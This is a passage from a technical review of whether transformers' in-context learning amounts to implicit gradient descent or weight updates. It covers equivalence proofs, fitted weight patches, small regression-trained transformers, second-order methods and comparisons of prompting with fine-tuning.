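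They checked this on a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs of its blocks with the context matched those with the patches instead to about $10^{-6}$. Because the equality is algebraic, this check can catch rounding problems and coding mistakes, but it doesn't test any hypothesis about how the network learns. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the proof to every token position and to the usual placement of normalization, before each part of the block. In that version, $a$ and $a_C$ are the full normalized inputs to the feedforward part, and the formula otherwise stays the same.

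Many current models have no biases, and their feedforward layers pass the input through two matrices and multiply the results. In *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2026) handle this by patching both matrices and putting the residual difference somewhere other than a bias. In Llama and Falcon, a second rank-one patch to the final feedforward matrix can absorb it. In Gemma, it goes into the scale factors of the last normalization. Their proof also covers mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only some of the feedforward layers.

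They tested it by having Gemma 3 1B write a weather forecast for Mars from the perspective of a slightly annoyed robot. For every new token, they computed new patches that incorporated the prompt and all the text so far. With 32-bit numbers, the patched model produced the same token as the original every time. With the less precise 16-bit format common in practice, it matched 87.5% of tokens, because the Gemma patch divides by numbers that can be close to zero. A more stable version of the patch raised this to 100%.

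### Gradient descent on a loss made to fit

Reading a prompt one token at a time produces a sequence of patches, and so a sequence of equivalent weights $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$. Dherin and colleagues prove that each step in this sequence is a gradient step with learning rate $1/\lVert a\rVert^2$. But the proof chooses the loss to fit each step, and the loss can be different every time, so the result doesn't show that the model trains itself on its prompt.

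They concede this in their Remark 2.7. Take any sequence of updates $W_{i+1} = W_i + G_i$ and define the loss at step $i$ as

$$L_i(W) = -\tfrac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{trace}(G_i^{T}W)$$

The gradient of this loss is $-G_i/h$, so a gradient step with learning rate $h$ adds exactly $G_i$. For example, suppose a single weight changes arbitrarily from 2 to 5 and then to 1. With a learning rate of 1, the first change is a gradient descent step on the loss $-3w$ and the second is a step on the loss $4w$, although neither loss is related to a task.

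The theorem also holds for any prompt, including random tokens, and for an untrained network with random weights, so it doesn't show whether a model learns from its context. Dherin and colleagues applied it both to attention and to a recurrent layer, which passes a running summary from token to token. As regression examples accumulated, the changes between successive patches shrank towards zero for attention but stayed erratic for the recurrent layer. They link this erratic behaviour to the poor in-context learning of recurrent networks. The equivalence is exact in both cases, so any difference in learning has to come from the contents of the patches.

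Dherin and colleagues therefore rely more on the structure of the updates, each of which reflects the effect of adding one more token. With linear attention and hand-picked weights, the loss becomes squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction. Dherin and colleagues also trained a one-layer softmax transformer on linear regression and compared its patches with the weight changes from fine-tuning a copy by gradient descent on the same examples. The test loss fell similarly in both cases, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This similarity is better evidence than the theorem, because an untrained network would not show it. But any two updates that improve the same predictions should align somewhat, and the experiment doesn't show how the transformer arrived at its answer.

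### Equivalent and executed computation

Dherin and colleagues use "implicit" to mean that the forward pass has the same output as a different computation that the hardware never performs. An ordinary pass computes $a_C$, but not $\Delta W$ or $a$, which would take a separate run without the context. We can write the patch down only after attention has processed the whole prompt. The patch expresses the result in another form, so it can't explain how attention produced that result.

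This matters for the scale of evidence described earlier because probes and activation patching need intermediate results that the network computes, and it never computes an implicit patch. Linear attention can be calculated in two equivalent orders, but only one forms the fast-weight matrix $S$, which a researcher could then edit to alter later predictions. The same trained layer can therefore execute a weight update or only be equivalent to one, depending on the order of the arithmetic.

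An implicit patch has no definite location either. Goldwaser and colleagues note that infinitely many weight updates give the same output. In theory, the last layer could hold the entire effect of the context, but this causes numerical problems in practice. They prefer to spread the effect over all layers because the changes are then smaller. That is a reasonable engineering choice, but it doesn't show where the model's computation happens. They acknowledge in their limitations that proving context can be compressed this way doesn't imply that the transformer runs such a learning algorithm. Yet in their conclusion they describe models that "implicitly fine-tune themselves on their context", which is safer to read as a claim about outputs than about the mechanism.

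### One patch for many queries

A patch that has to be recomputed for every token saves no work, since computing it requires the prompt. An engineer who wants to drop the prompt for good needs a fixed patch, and has to accept some error. Dherin and colleagues propose choosing the matrix $M$ that comes closest to the exact patches over $n$ sample queries, by least squares:

$$M = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} W\delta_i\,a_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i a_i^{T}\Big)^{-1},\qquad \delta_i = a_{C,i}-a_i$$

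For the three queries in the example, this gives

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac{2}{3} & \tfrac{4}{3}\\ 2 & -1\end{pmatrix}$$

The correct result is (2, 3) for every query. The patched layer produces (1.33, 2) for queries 1 and 2, which is a third too low, and (2.67, 4) for query 3, which is a third too high. A fixed patch works better when the context has similar effects on different queries.

*Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a procedure for whole models. The procedure fits a matrix and a constant vector at each layer in order, with a penalty on large entries. The best constant vector is the average difference that the instruction makes, which helps explain why researchers can steer models by adding averaged activation differences. Ten examples were enough for a patched Gemma 3 1B to add and multiply short lists of numbers with 100%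 accuracy without the instruction. The patched model translated French words into English with 92.7% accuracy, compared with 97.4% when the instruction was in the prompt, and named the capitals of countries with 47.6% accuracy, compared with 79.0%. The patches could also store an invented dictionary of 32 entries with 91% accuracy, but performance dropped sharply when the questions used a different template from the one used for fitting.

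Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) got less encouraging results when they tested these patches on 12 classification benchmarks in *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*. Llama-3.2-3B averaged 73.5% accuracy with no examples, 78.6% with examples in the prompt and 70.8% with the fixed patch. The drop below the no-example score came entirely from one benchmark of science questions, where accuracy fell from 87.0% to 45.7%. On the larger Gemma-2-27B, the patch raised accuracy from 82.2% to 84.7%, about half the gain from putting examples in the prompt.

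Woo and colleagues had more success patching the last matrix of each attention part, where the heads' outputs come together. They fitted a linear correction to it, which raised Llama's average to 80.7%, higher than with examples in the prompt, though the fitting used 25 labelled examples per class. The constant part of the correction alone gave 72.8%, and the part that depends on the input gave 80.6%. For these tasks at least, the effect of the examples varies with the input, so no single added vector can reproduce it. A fixed patch can also work alongside the context instead of replacing it. *PatchKV* (2026) describes one, fitted on reference queries, that compensates for compressing the cache of keys and values.

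### Exact storage and context distillation

With linear attention, a fixed change of weights can reproduce a prompt's effect exactly, because the prompt affects such a layer only through the fast-weight matrix $S$, which doesn't depend on the query. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, save this matrix and add it to the one the layer builds from later tokens. They store it in a new set of weights because the existing attention weights can't hold it. If the input vectors are zero, their keys and values are zero whatever those weights are, but the deleted prompt's contribution is generally not zero.

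Chen and colleagues tested the method on a 12-layer model and sequences of letters in which certain letters, after their first appearance, always have the same successor. The model predicted the successors with 99.95% accuracy when the prompt revealed them, 2.23% without the prompt, and 99.95% with the saved matrices instead. The conversion involved no new learning, because $S$ was already in the activations and was only moved into the weights, where it remains after the prompt is removed. For softmax attention, they could only approximate the matrix. In GPT-2, deleting the prompt changed the model's output scores by 16.56%, and the saved matrices reduced this error to 9.17%.

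Dherin and colleagues present their theorem as a counterpoint to this work, since changing feedforward weights can exactly reproduce the effect of a context and changing attention weights can't. But the two results concern different problems, because Chen and colleagues wanted one change that works for every query, and the feedforward change works for only one.

The older approach is context distillation. A copy of the model with the prompt acts as the teacher, and a copy without it is the student. Gradient descent adjusts the student's weights until its predictions match the teacher's. The method doesn't depend on the type of attention, but it is only approximate and requires a training run. Here optimization does change the weights, but it runs in a training program rather than in the model's forward pass.

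### Frontier models as weight editors

In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (November 2026), Skianis and Likas tried to move tasks from the prompt into the weights by giving a frontier model direct access to the weights of a small one, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 494 million parameters. The frontier model, or editor, received 16 solved examples of a task and the exact format of the test questions. It could run the small model at most 50 times and overwrite any weight, but it couldn't compute gradients. Its instructions didn't mention in-context learning. Skianis and Likas used six tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, translating from English to French, and adding 7 to a number, each with three random choices of examples.

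The small model scored 0.3% on the bare questions. The table shows its average accuracy with the examples in the prompt or with changed weights, and the typical number of weights changed. It also shows the accuracy when the test questions used question-and-answer wording instead of the original input-and-output format.

| Method | Accuracy | Entries changed (median) | Accuracy, new wording |
|---|---|---|---|
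| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% | none | 89.1% |
| Editor: Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% | 8,512 | 13.4% |
| Editor: Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4,358,075 | 31.1% |
| Editor: Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0% | 374,080 | 16.0% |
| Editor: GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 545,664 | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 86.5% | 494,018,107 | 56.0% |
| Context distillation | 88.0% | 494,015,687 | 61.9% |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with small added matrices) | 87.9% | 22,020,064 | 59.6% |
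| Rank-one fine-tuning of one matrix | 88.2% | 4,358,143 | 48.1% |
| Implicit rank-one patch | 12.8% | 8,716,255 | 13.5% |

On the original wording, the editors match both prompting and fine-tuning, and no difference is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But the editors' scores cover only finished runs, and counting unfinished runs as they stood lowers Opus 5.5's score to 80.5%. The editors also had the advantage of more data in about half of the runs, where they wrote extra examples from their own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Gemini 4 Argon scored 85.8% and GPT-6 Astra 81.0%, compared with 86.5% to 88.2% for the fine-tuning methods. Fable 5.1, which they tested on only one choice of examples, fell to 79.5%.

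The implicit rank-one patch did badly, but this doesn't contradict the theorem, which requires a separate patch for each query at every layer, along with a correction for the residual path. Skianis and Likas averaged the patches for the 16 examples and applied the result to a single layer, without the correction. They tuned only the layer and the strength of the patch, and they say a better implementation might score higher.

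In most runs, the editors measured the average shift that the examples cause in the residual stream at the prompt's last token, and wrote that shift into the weights. This shift is the task vector, which other researchers had already found in studies of in-context learning. The sparsest edits needed only a few feedforward units. The input weights of each unit make it respond to the prompt's format, and its output weights make it add the task vector when it responds. The units distinguished poorly between tasks. In the successful edits of this type, the largest unit had a typical activation of 6.1 on its own task, 4.0 on the other five tasks and 0 on ordinary text.

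A unit like this can't respond to a format it doesn't detect, which explains the collapse under the new wording. Skianis and Likas then told GPT-6 Astra that the score would be an average over four wordings, and showed it all four. The average rose from 32.3% to 77.9%, while accuracy on the original wording fell from 92.6% to 83.8%. On five further wordings, these edits reached only 20.9%. Fine-tuning did little better, at 17.1% to 29.8%. Prompting reached 79.9%, but it had an advantage because the examples in the prompt also used the new wording.

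Some of the edits also show that matching answers are little evidence of a matching process. In Llama-3.2-1B, Gemini 4 Argon's edits for doubling a number and for adding 7 both scored 100%, where 16 examples in the prompt had scored 83.4% and 80.6%. Skianis and Likas used cosine similarity to compare how the edits and the examples changed the residual stream. This measure is 1 for shifts in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, and it was 0.01 and 0.00 for these two tasks.

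## Small transformers trained on regression problems

To find out how a network reaches its answers, most researchers have chosen linear regression, a task simple enough that they can write down the plausible algorithms and compare each one with the network. Each prompt contains inputs $x_1, x_2, \dots$ with their targets $y_i = w\cdot x_i$, followed by a new input whose target the network must predict. The vector $w$ is different in every prompt, so the network has to work it out from the examples.

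### Fitting a function from the prompt

In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) trained a 12-layer transformer from scratch on 32 million such prompts, with 20-dimensional inputs. They scaled the squared error so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. With 20 examples there are as many equations as unknowns, so least squares, the optimal method for this problem, finds $w$ exactly. The transformer's error was 0.02 with 20 examples and 0.0006 with 40.

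Memorizing the training vectors can't explain the network's accuracy on new ones. If it predicted with the closest of the 32 million vectors $w$ in its training data, its error would be about 0.2. Garg and colleagues also trained a network on only 10,000 different vectors. It did about as well on new vectors as the first network, although using the closest training vector would give an error of 0.5.

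They also tested the network on unusual prompts. In one test, every example input had the same pattern of positive and negative components, and the new input almost always had a different pattern. The error with 40 examples was only 0.004, so the network was not simply copying the targets of nearby examples. When they added noise to the targets, the network's error peaked at around 20 examples, which is a well-known weakness of least squares. But when they tripled the size of the inputs, the error with 40 examples rose to 0.58, while least squares would still have been exact. The network had learned something that behaves like least squares on inputs roughly as large as those used in training.

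The same training method works for functions that are harder to learn. Given 100 examples from a random decision tree, a transformer trained on such trees had an error of 0.12, compared with 0.62 for XGBoost, a standard tree-learning program. XGBoost's error fell to 0.31 when Garg and colleagues gave it only the signs of the inputs, which are all these trees use. Nobody had written down the algorithm the transformer was using, and Garg and colleagues suggest that reverse-engineering it might produce a new method for learning trees.

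### Telling algorithms apart

With plenty of clean examples, every good regression algorithm makes nearly the same predictions, so accuracy can't reveal which one a network runs. Experiments need conditions in which the algorithms disagree:

| Condition | How the algorithms differ |
|---|---|
| Fewer examples than dimensions | Many vectors $w$ fit the examples perfectly, and different algorithms arrive at different ones |
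| Noisy targets | Least squares fits the noise, while ridge regression shrinks $w$ towards zero |
| Inputs that vary far more in some directions than in others | Gradient descent needs many more steps, Newton's method only a few more |
| Inputs larger than those in training | An exact solver still works, but a gradient step with a fixed learning rate overshoots |
| Predictions read out after each layer | The error falls faster for some algorithms than for others |

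Suppose the prompt contains a single two-dimensional example, the input (1, 1) with target 2. The weight vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit it exactly, but for a new input of (1, −1) they predict 2, −2 and 0. When several vectors fit, least squares conventionally chooses the shortest, which here is (1, 1), so a network that predicts 0 is behaving like least squares.

Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, used two measures of how closely a transformer agrees with a given learning algorithm. The first is the squared difference between the network's prediction and the algorithm's. For the second, they kept the examples fixed, ran the network on many new inputs, and fitted a linear function to its predictions. The function's coefficients are the weight vector the network behaves as if it had learned. On 8-dimensional problems,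 a 16-layer transformer agreed closely with least squares on both measures, even with fewer than eight examples. Nearest-neighbour averaging, ridge regression and a single gradient step matched the transformer less well.

Two sums over the examples determine the solutions, $S = \sum_i x_ix_i^T$ and $m = \sum_i y_ix_i$. Least squares computes $S^{-1}m$ when $S$ has an inverse, and ridge regression computes

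$$w = (S+\lambda I)^{-1}m$$

where a larger $\lambda$ shrinks $w$ more. For the examples used earlier, $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, $S = 5$ and $m = 10$. Least squares gives a slope of 2, and ridge regression with $\lambda = 1$ gives 1.67. When the targets contain random noise, the best $\lambda$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the true weights.

Akyürek and colleagues varied the variances of the noise and the true weights, and in each case the transformer's predictions were closest to ridge regression with the best $\lambda$. Garg and colleagues' network, which had trained on clean targets, behaved like ordinary least squares on noisy prompts, although some shrinkage would have helped. The ridge regression objective includes a penalty on large weights. In this network, training had set that penalty, and noise in the prompt didn't change it.

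The best-matching algorithm also depended on depth. One-layer transformers were closest to a single gradient step, though the match was poor. Those with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares.

Akyürek and colleagues then used probes to look inside the network on 4-dimensional problems. The probes could recover $m$ from about layer 7 and the least-squares weight vector from about layer 12, the order one would expect if the network first adds up the examples and then solves for $w$. A probe with a hidden layer worked better than a linear one, so the encoding is more complicated than in the hand-built constructions, and the probe might have been doing some of the computation itself. As a control, they probed a transformer trained with the same $w$ in every prompt, which had nothing to learn from the examples. Probes recovered the sums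 much less accurately there. But gradient descent and ridge regression both involve these quantities, so finding them doesn't show which method the network uses. Akyürek and colleagues also didn't alter the encoded vector to see whether the predictions would change accordingly.

### One linear layer, one gradient step

Von Oswald and colleagues compared a trained linear attention layer with one they had constructed to take one gradient step, using 10,000 new problems. They trained the first layer on prompts with 10 examples in 10 dimensions, where each token contained an input and its target. In the constructed layer, they tuned only the learning rate.

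The two layers had the same loss and made almost identical predictions. Their sensitivities, meaning how much the prediction changes when each component of the new input changes, had a cosine similarity close to 1. For a linear predictor, the sensitivities are the weight vector it has fitted to the examples.

All of this could still be true of two layers that work differently, so they also compared the weights. After correcting for a scale factor that doesn't affect the output, they averaged the trained matrices with the constructed ones, and the averaged layer had the same loss. If training had found an unrelated solution, averaging would probably have made the loss much worse. Plots of the matrices also show the match.

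The two layers also failed under the same conditions. On inputs larger than those in training, both losses rose in the same way, because a learning rate that suits one range of inputs is too large for a wider range. Both layers also diverged when von Oswald and colleagues applied each one repeatedly, but after they scaled every update down to 75%, both losses fell steadily for 50 repetitions. The evidence for this small network therefore includes the mechanism and correct predictions of when it fails.

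Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, explain why training ends up there. They proved that, for a single linear attention layer and random regression problems with normally distributed inputs, the lowest possible training loss belongs to a layer that takes one step of preconditioned gradient descent:

$$w \leftarrow w - A\,\nabla L(w)$$

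The matrix $A$, called the preconditioner, allows a different step size in each direction. If the inputs have variance $v_i$ in direction $i$ and the prompt has $n$ examples, the best step size in that direction is

$$a_i = \frac{1}{\frac{n+1}{n}v_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_k v_k}$$

If two directions have variances 4 and 1, the best step sizes with very many examples are 0.25 and 1, which exactly cancel the difference in variance. With 20 examples they are 0.22 and 0.77, and with only two they are 0.12 and 0.25. The second term in the denominator makes the steps smaller when there are few examples.

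If all directions have the same variance, all the step sizes are equal and the step is ordinary gradient descent. For 10 examples in 10 dimensions with variance 1, the formula then gives a step size of 10/21, and the step removes just under half of the expected squared error. Least squares would remove all of it, so a one-layer network that learns by gradient descent is not a very good learner, even though no single linear layer can do better.

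Training can get stuck before it reaches the best solution. According to Ahn and colleagues, *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, 2023) proves that gradient descent on the layer's weights converges to the same global optimum. For one linear attention layer, theory therefore shows both which algorithm minimizes the training loss and that training learns it.

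The preconditioner $A$ is part of the weights. Training fits it to the typical prompt, and the layer then applies the same $A$ to every prompt, however unusual. Only the gradient comes from the examples in the prompt, so the learned algorithm combines optimization done during training with optimization done in the forward pass.

### Several layers and GD++

If every layer took a plain gradient step, a trained five-layer network should perform like five steps of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues found that the trained networks did better than this, and that their sensitivities drifted away from those of gradient descent as training went on. They could describe what the networks did with a variant that they named GD++. In addition to the gradient step on the targets, each layer changes the inputs:

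$$x_j \leftarrow (I-\gamma S)\,x_j$$

A linear attention layer can do this at the same time as the gradient step, since $Sx_j = \sum_i x_i(x_i\cdot x_j)$ is another sum of vectors weighted by dot products.

The change helps because gradient descent has trouble when the loss is steep in some directions and shallow in others. The steepest direction limits the learning rate, so progress in the shallow ones is slow. The steepness in each direction is an eigenvalue $s$ of $S$, and the new inputs turn it into

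$$s\,(1-\gamma s)^2$$

With $\gamma = 0.1$, eigenvalues of 4 and 1 become 1.44 and 0.81. The steepest direction goes from four times as steep as the shallowest to less than twice as steep, so the next gradient step can make good progress in both. Von Oswald and colleagues call this a curvature correction.

They first tested a network that applies the same layer twice. With one value of $\gamma$ for both steps, GD++ matched the network's loss and sensitivities, and averaging the trained and constructed weights again worked. For a five-layer network with different weights in each layer, they had to tune a learning rate and a $\gamma$ for every layer, ten numbers in total. GD++ then matched the network's behaviour almost perfectly, but averaging the weights raised the loss. They think a better correction for scale factors might fix this. For now, the evidence for the five-layer network is mainly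 about its behaviour.

The match also gets weaker as the network becomes more like an ordinary transformer. A single softmax head did not reach the loss of one gradient step. Two heads came much closer but still fell slightly short. The trained weights showed one head cancelling the unwanted part of the other, as in the approximate construction described earlier. Adding layer normalization, another standard component, worsened both the performance and the match.

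Von Oswald and colleagues also tried prompts that put inputs and targets in separate tokens. On these, a two-layer network matched one step of gradient descent rather than two. Shortly before the network's loss dropped to that level, the first layer's output for each token became sensitive to the next token. Apparently the first layer had learned to join each input to its target, leaving only the second layer to learn from the pairs. This worked only when the first layer used softmax.

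### Second-order methods

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, studied a more standard network, a 12-layer softmax transformer of the kind that Garg and colleagues had used. They argue that it isn't running gradient descent at all, but something close to Newton's method. For regression, this means improving an estimate $M$ of the inverse of $S$ by repeating

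$$M \leftarrow 2M - MSM$$

and predicting with the weights $Mm$. In the running example, $S = 5$, so $M$ should reach 0.2. Starting from 0.1, it goes to 0.15, 0.1875 and 0.1992. The relative error falls from 50% to 25%, 6.25% and 0.4%, squaring at every step. Gradient descent with the learning rate used earlier removes only a quarter of the remaining error per step. A better learning rate would solve this one-dimensional example at once, but in several dimensions no single rate suits every direction.

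To compare rates, Fu and colleagues froze the network and trained a new readout for each layer, which gave them twelve predictions. They then found how many steps of each algorithm best matched each layer. From layer 3 to layer 9, every layer corresponded to about three more Newton steps. The number of gradient descent steps needed to match the same layers grew exponentially, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of gradient steps.

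Their most telling test used inputs with 100 times as much variance in half of the directions as in the other half. They chose the directions at random for each prompt, so no fixed preconditioner in the weights, such as the one Ahn and colleagues found, could help. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps. The 12-layer transformer matched 21 steps of Newton's method, just as it did on inputs with equal variances. Plain gradient descent at one step per layer could not have done this.

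Fu and colleagues don't claim that the network runs this exact method. BFGS, another algorithm that uses curvature information, also improved at a similar rate to the layers. Fu and colleagues proved that a transformer can carry out $k$ Newton steps in $k+8$ layers, but the proof uses attention without softmax or a causal mask. They did not check whether the trained network contained the weights constructed in the proof.

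GD++ is also closer to Newton's method than its name suggests. After $k$ steps of gradient descent, the solution involves powers of $S$ up to about $k$, while Newton's method roughly doubles the highest power at each step. The input change in GD++ replaces $s$ with $s(1-\gamma s)^2$, a cubic, so it triples the highest power with each layer. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, Vladymyrov and colleagues (2024) offer a theorem about linear transformers as a plausible explanation of the Newton-like results. Fu and colleagues accept that a variant of gradient descent can reach second-order rates by approximating the inverse implicitly. In *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024) showed that two layers of linear attention can perform one Newton step towards a matrix inverse. They extended the approach to logistic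 regression, using linear attention with ordinary feedforward layers. The disagreement is therefore partly about names, because a layer can take a gradient step on the targets and also get the benefits of a second-order method by reshaping the inputs.

### Building a dataset from a sequence

In all these experiments the prompt came as a list of problems and answers. Language models train on running text, where nothing marks a token as an input or a target. In *Uncovering Mesa-Optimization Algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald and colleagues moved a step closer to this by training transformers to predict the next element of a sequence. In the simplest case, a hidden matrix, new for each sequence, turns each vector $s_t$ into the next one, apart from some noise. The network can estimate this matrix by treating every neighbouring pair in the sequence as a training example and minimizing

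$$L_t(\Phi) = \tfrac12\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\lVert s_{i+1}-\Phi s_i\rVert^2$$

For a sequence of four vectors, the examples are $s_1\to s_2$, $s_2\to s_3$ and $s_3\to s_4$. Applying the fitted matrix to $s_4$ gives the prediction for $s_5$.

This suggests two stages, and the first is easy to check. Early layers should copy each vector into the next position, so that both members of a pair are in one place. In seven-layer softmax transformers with feedforward layers and normalization, linear probes could recover the previous vector almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer, but not earlier vectors. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained networks on sequences that showed only part of the hidden state, where a single earlier observation isn't enough to predict the next. In these networks the probes could recover about four earlier observations, so what the first layer collects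 depends on the regression problem.

They expected the second stage to use something other than repeated gradient steps, which become biased and slow with a causal mask. They constructed an alternative in which successive layers multiply each input by an increasingly accurate approximation to the inverse of $S$ (plus a small penalty term), after which one gradient step gives nearly the least-squares answer. The evidence that trained networks do this comes from probes. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, a short talk on this work, von Oswald showed that probes for both the correct prediction and the transformed input become more accurate from layer to layer, but described the result as "cherry picked".

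The next-token setting is less artificial because the network has to find its own training pairs, but von Oswald and colleagues still designed the sequences so that regression on neighbouring pairs is the best strategy.

### How many tasks it takes

A network trained on only a few functions can memorize them instead of learning a general procedure. Garg and colleagues found that training on 1,000 different weight vectors was enough for some in-context learning of new ones, and that training on 10,000 brought the error close to that of the network trained on unlimited weight vectors. When they limited the number of complete prompts instead, the corresponding figures were 100,000 and one million. Von Oswald and colleagues found a similar effect with their single linear layer, which did not match gradient descent when trained on 128 problems but matched it almost perfectly when trained on more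 than about 2,000.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced how a network comes to memorize or to generalize. Instead of regression, they used Markov chains, which here generate sequences of ten symbols in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from a fixed set of chains. With few chains, it learned to recognize which chain a sequence came from and to retrieve that chain's probabilities from its weights. With many chains, it learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself. To do this, the first attention layer records the previous symbol at each position, and the second finds earlier occurrences of the current symbol and retrieves the symbols that followed them. Gibson and colleagues identified these circuits by replacing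 the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how much the predictions changed.

They found two thresholds in the number of chains. The first depends on how quickly the network memorizes during training. The generalizing circuit takes equally long to form however many chains there are, so it appears first only if memorizing is slow enough. Above the second threshold, the network lacks the capacity to store and retrieve the chains reliably. Between the two thresholds, the network first generalizes and later memorizes, losing its ability to handle new chains. A test for in-context learning can therefore give different results at different points in the same training run.

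Neither circuit is an optimizer in the sense used here. The generalizing circuit makes the best possible predictions for unfamiliar chains, but it does so by counting, not by improving a candidate step by step. Learning from context and optimizing in the forward pass are separate properties, and the regression experiments are interesting because the models in them seem to do both.

### Linearity and fitting after the fact

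The strongest results in this literature concern linear attention and linear regression. It is fair to question how much they show, because a linear attention layer can compute only a narrow range of functions. Of these, a gradient step on a linear model is the most useful for random regression problems, so it is not very surprising that trained layers compute it. Layers with softmax attention, which most language models use, match gradient descent less closely.

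A second objection to GD++ is that von Oswald and colleagues introduced it after plain gradient descent had failed to match the deeper networks, and they tuned extra parameters to make it fit. With enough freedom to choose and adjust an algorithm, one could probably describe many networks as optimizers. It also seems odd that a better algorithm appears in two-layer networks but not in one-layer ones.

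Changing the inputs doesn't help a one-layer network because only later layers can use the changed inputs. Ahn and colleagues note that the training loss of their three-layer network doesn't depend on how the last layer changes the inputs.

Ahn and colleagues also provide the best reply to the charge that GD++ was fitted after the fact, because they derived it from the training loss. For linear attention layers with certain matrix entries fixed at zero, they looked for critical points, where the loss has zero gradient and training could stop. When the inputs have equal variance in all directions, one family of these points implements exactly GD++, up to the step sizes. When the variances differ, the theory predicts that the layers also precondition their gradient steps with the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix, which was not part of the algorithm von Oswald and colleagues had fitted.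 Ahn and colleagues trained three-layer networks on five-dimensional problems with unequal variances, and the weights converged to the predicted form while the loss approached zero. They did not prove that training always ends there, and they found that the loss can have other critical points.

Von Oswald and colleagues read $\gamma$ from the weights of looped two-layer networks and found 0.179 for prompts with 10 examples, 0.099 for 25, 0.056 for 50 and 0.029 for 100. The eigenvalues of $S$ grow with the number of examples, so a useful correction has to shrink in about this way. A rough calculation of the best $\gamma$ gave values only slightly larger than the trained ones.

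The complaint about linearity is harder to answer. Fu and colleagues' results cover a standard softmax transformer, and its success on badly scaled inputs is difficult to explain unless it uses curvature iteratively in some way. But this is evidence about how fast predictions improve. Nobody has traced the computation through the heads and layers, as von Oswald and colleagues could with one linear layer, so Fu and colleagues' result is less secure.

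Another limitation, whatever the type of attention, is that all of these regression networks were trained on problems for which fitting a model to the context is the best way to reduce the loss. That may not be the best way to predict ordinary text. For example, a language model given a list of countries and capitals may only need to identify which stored facts to retrieve. Garg and colleagues left open how far large language models learn from the examples in their prompts in the way that these small networks do.

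## Tests of in-context learning in pretrained language models

Language models trained on ordinary text also get better at a task when the prompt contains a few examples. To find out whether they learn from those examples by gradient descent, researchers have compared a model prompted with examples to a copy fine-tuned on the same examples.

### Prompting and fine-tuning compared

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022) describe in-context learning as "implicit finetuning". They apply the dual form to attention without the softmax, where the examples have the same effect as a change to the matrix that the query's own text produces. They call the examples' value vectors "meta-gradients". But this description fits any linear attention layer, whether or not it optimizes anything, so the evidence for their claim has to come from their experiments.

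"Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?" compared prompting with fine-tuning in two GPT models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six text classification datasets. Prompting corrected 86% of the mistakes that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model and 89% in the larger one. The changes that the two methods made to the attention layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger one, compared with about zero for random changes. Fine-tuning also made the model's attention weights more similar to those of the prompted model, raising the similarity from 0.34 to 0.44 in the smaller model.

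Several of the similarities that Dai and colleagues report between prompting and fine-tuning result from how they set up the comparison. They fine-tuned only the key and value matrices, took one step per example, and kept the examples, their order and their format the same as in the prompt. They then list the examples, their order and the focus on attention as properties that prompting and fine-tuning share. The only other property they list is that both perform gradient descent, which is the claim being tested.

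The measurements are also not strong evidence that prompting works like fine-tuning, since two changes that improve the same predictions should be somewhat alike anyway. On SST-2, a set of movie reviews to label as positive or negative, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 70.5% to 73.9%, while prompting raised it to 92.7%. At that accuracy, prompting will correct most of fine-tuning's mistakes, however it works.

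### Untrained models as a baseline

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated these measurements in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* and found a flaw in how Dai and colleagues compared attention outputs. Dai and colleagues scaled every output to length one before they subtracted the output without examples, $z$. Suppose that prompting adds a random vector $r$ to $z$ and fine-tuning adds an unrelated random vector $r'$, each with a squared length of $3\lVert z\rVert^2$. Random vectors with many components are nearly perpendicular to each other and to $z$, so both new outputs are twice as long as $z$. After scaling, the two changes point along $r-z$ and $r'-z$, and their similarity is

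$$\frac{(r-z)\cdot(r'-z)}{\lVert r-z\rVert\,\lVert r'-z\rVert} = \frac{\lVert z\rVert^2}{2\lVert z\rVert\cdot 2\lVert z\rVert} = \frac14$$

Pure noise can therefore score 0.25, higher than both averages Dai and colleagues reported. When Deutch and colleagues left out the scaling, the average for the smaller model fell from 0.19 to 0.10. They also changed the third measure to compare changes in attention weights instead of the weights themselves.

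They then ran both corrected measures on models with random weights, which can't have learned to optimize anything. The table gives averages over five of the datasets.

| Model | Similarity of changes in attention outputs | Similarity of changes in attention weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Random weights, with trained embeddings and normalization | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Random weights throughout | 0.09 | 0.15 |

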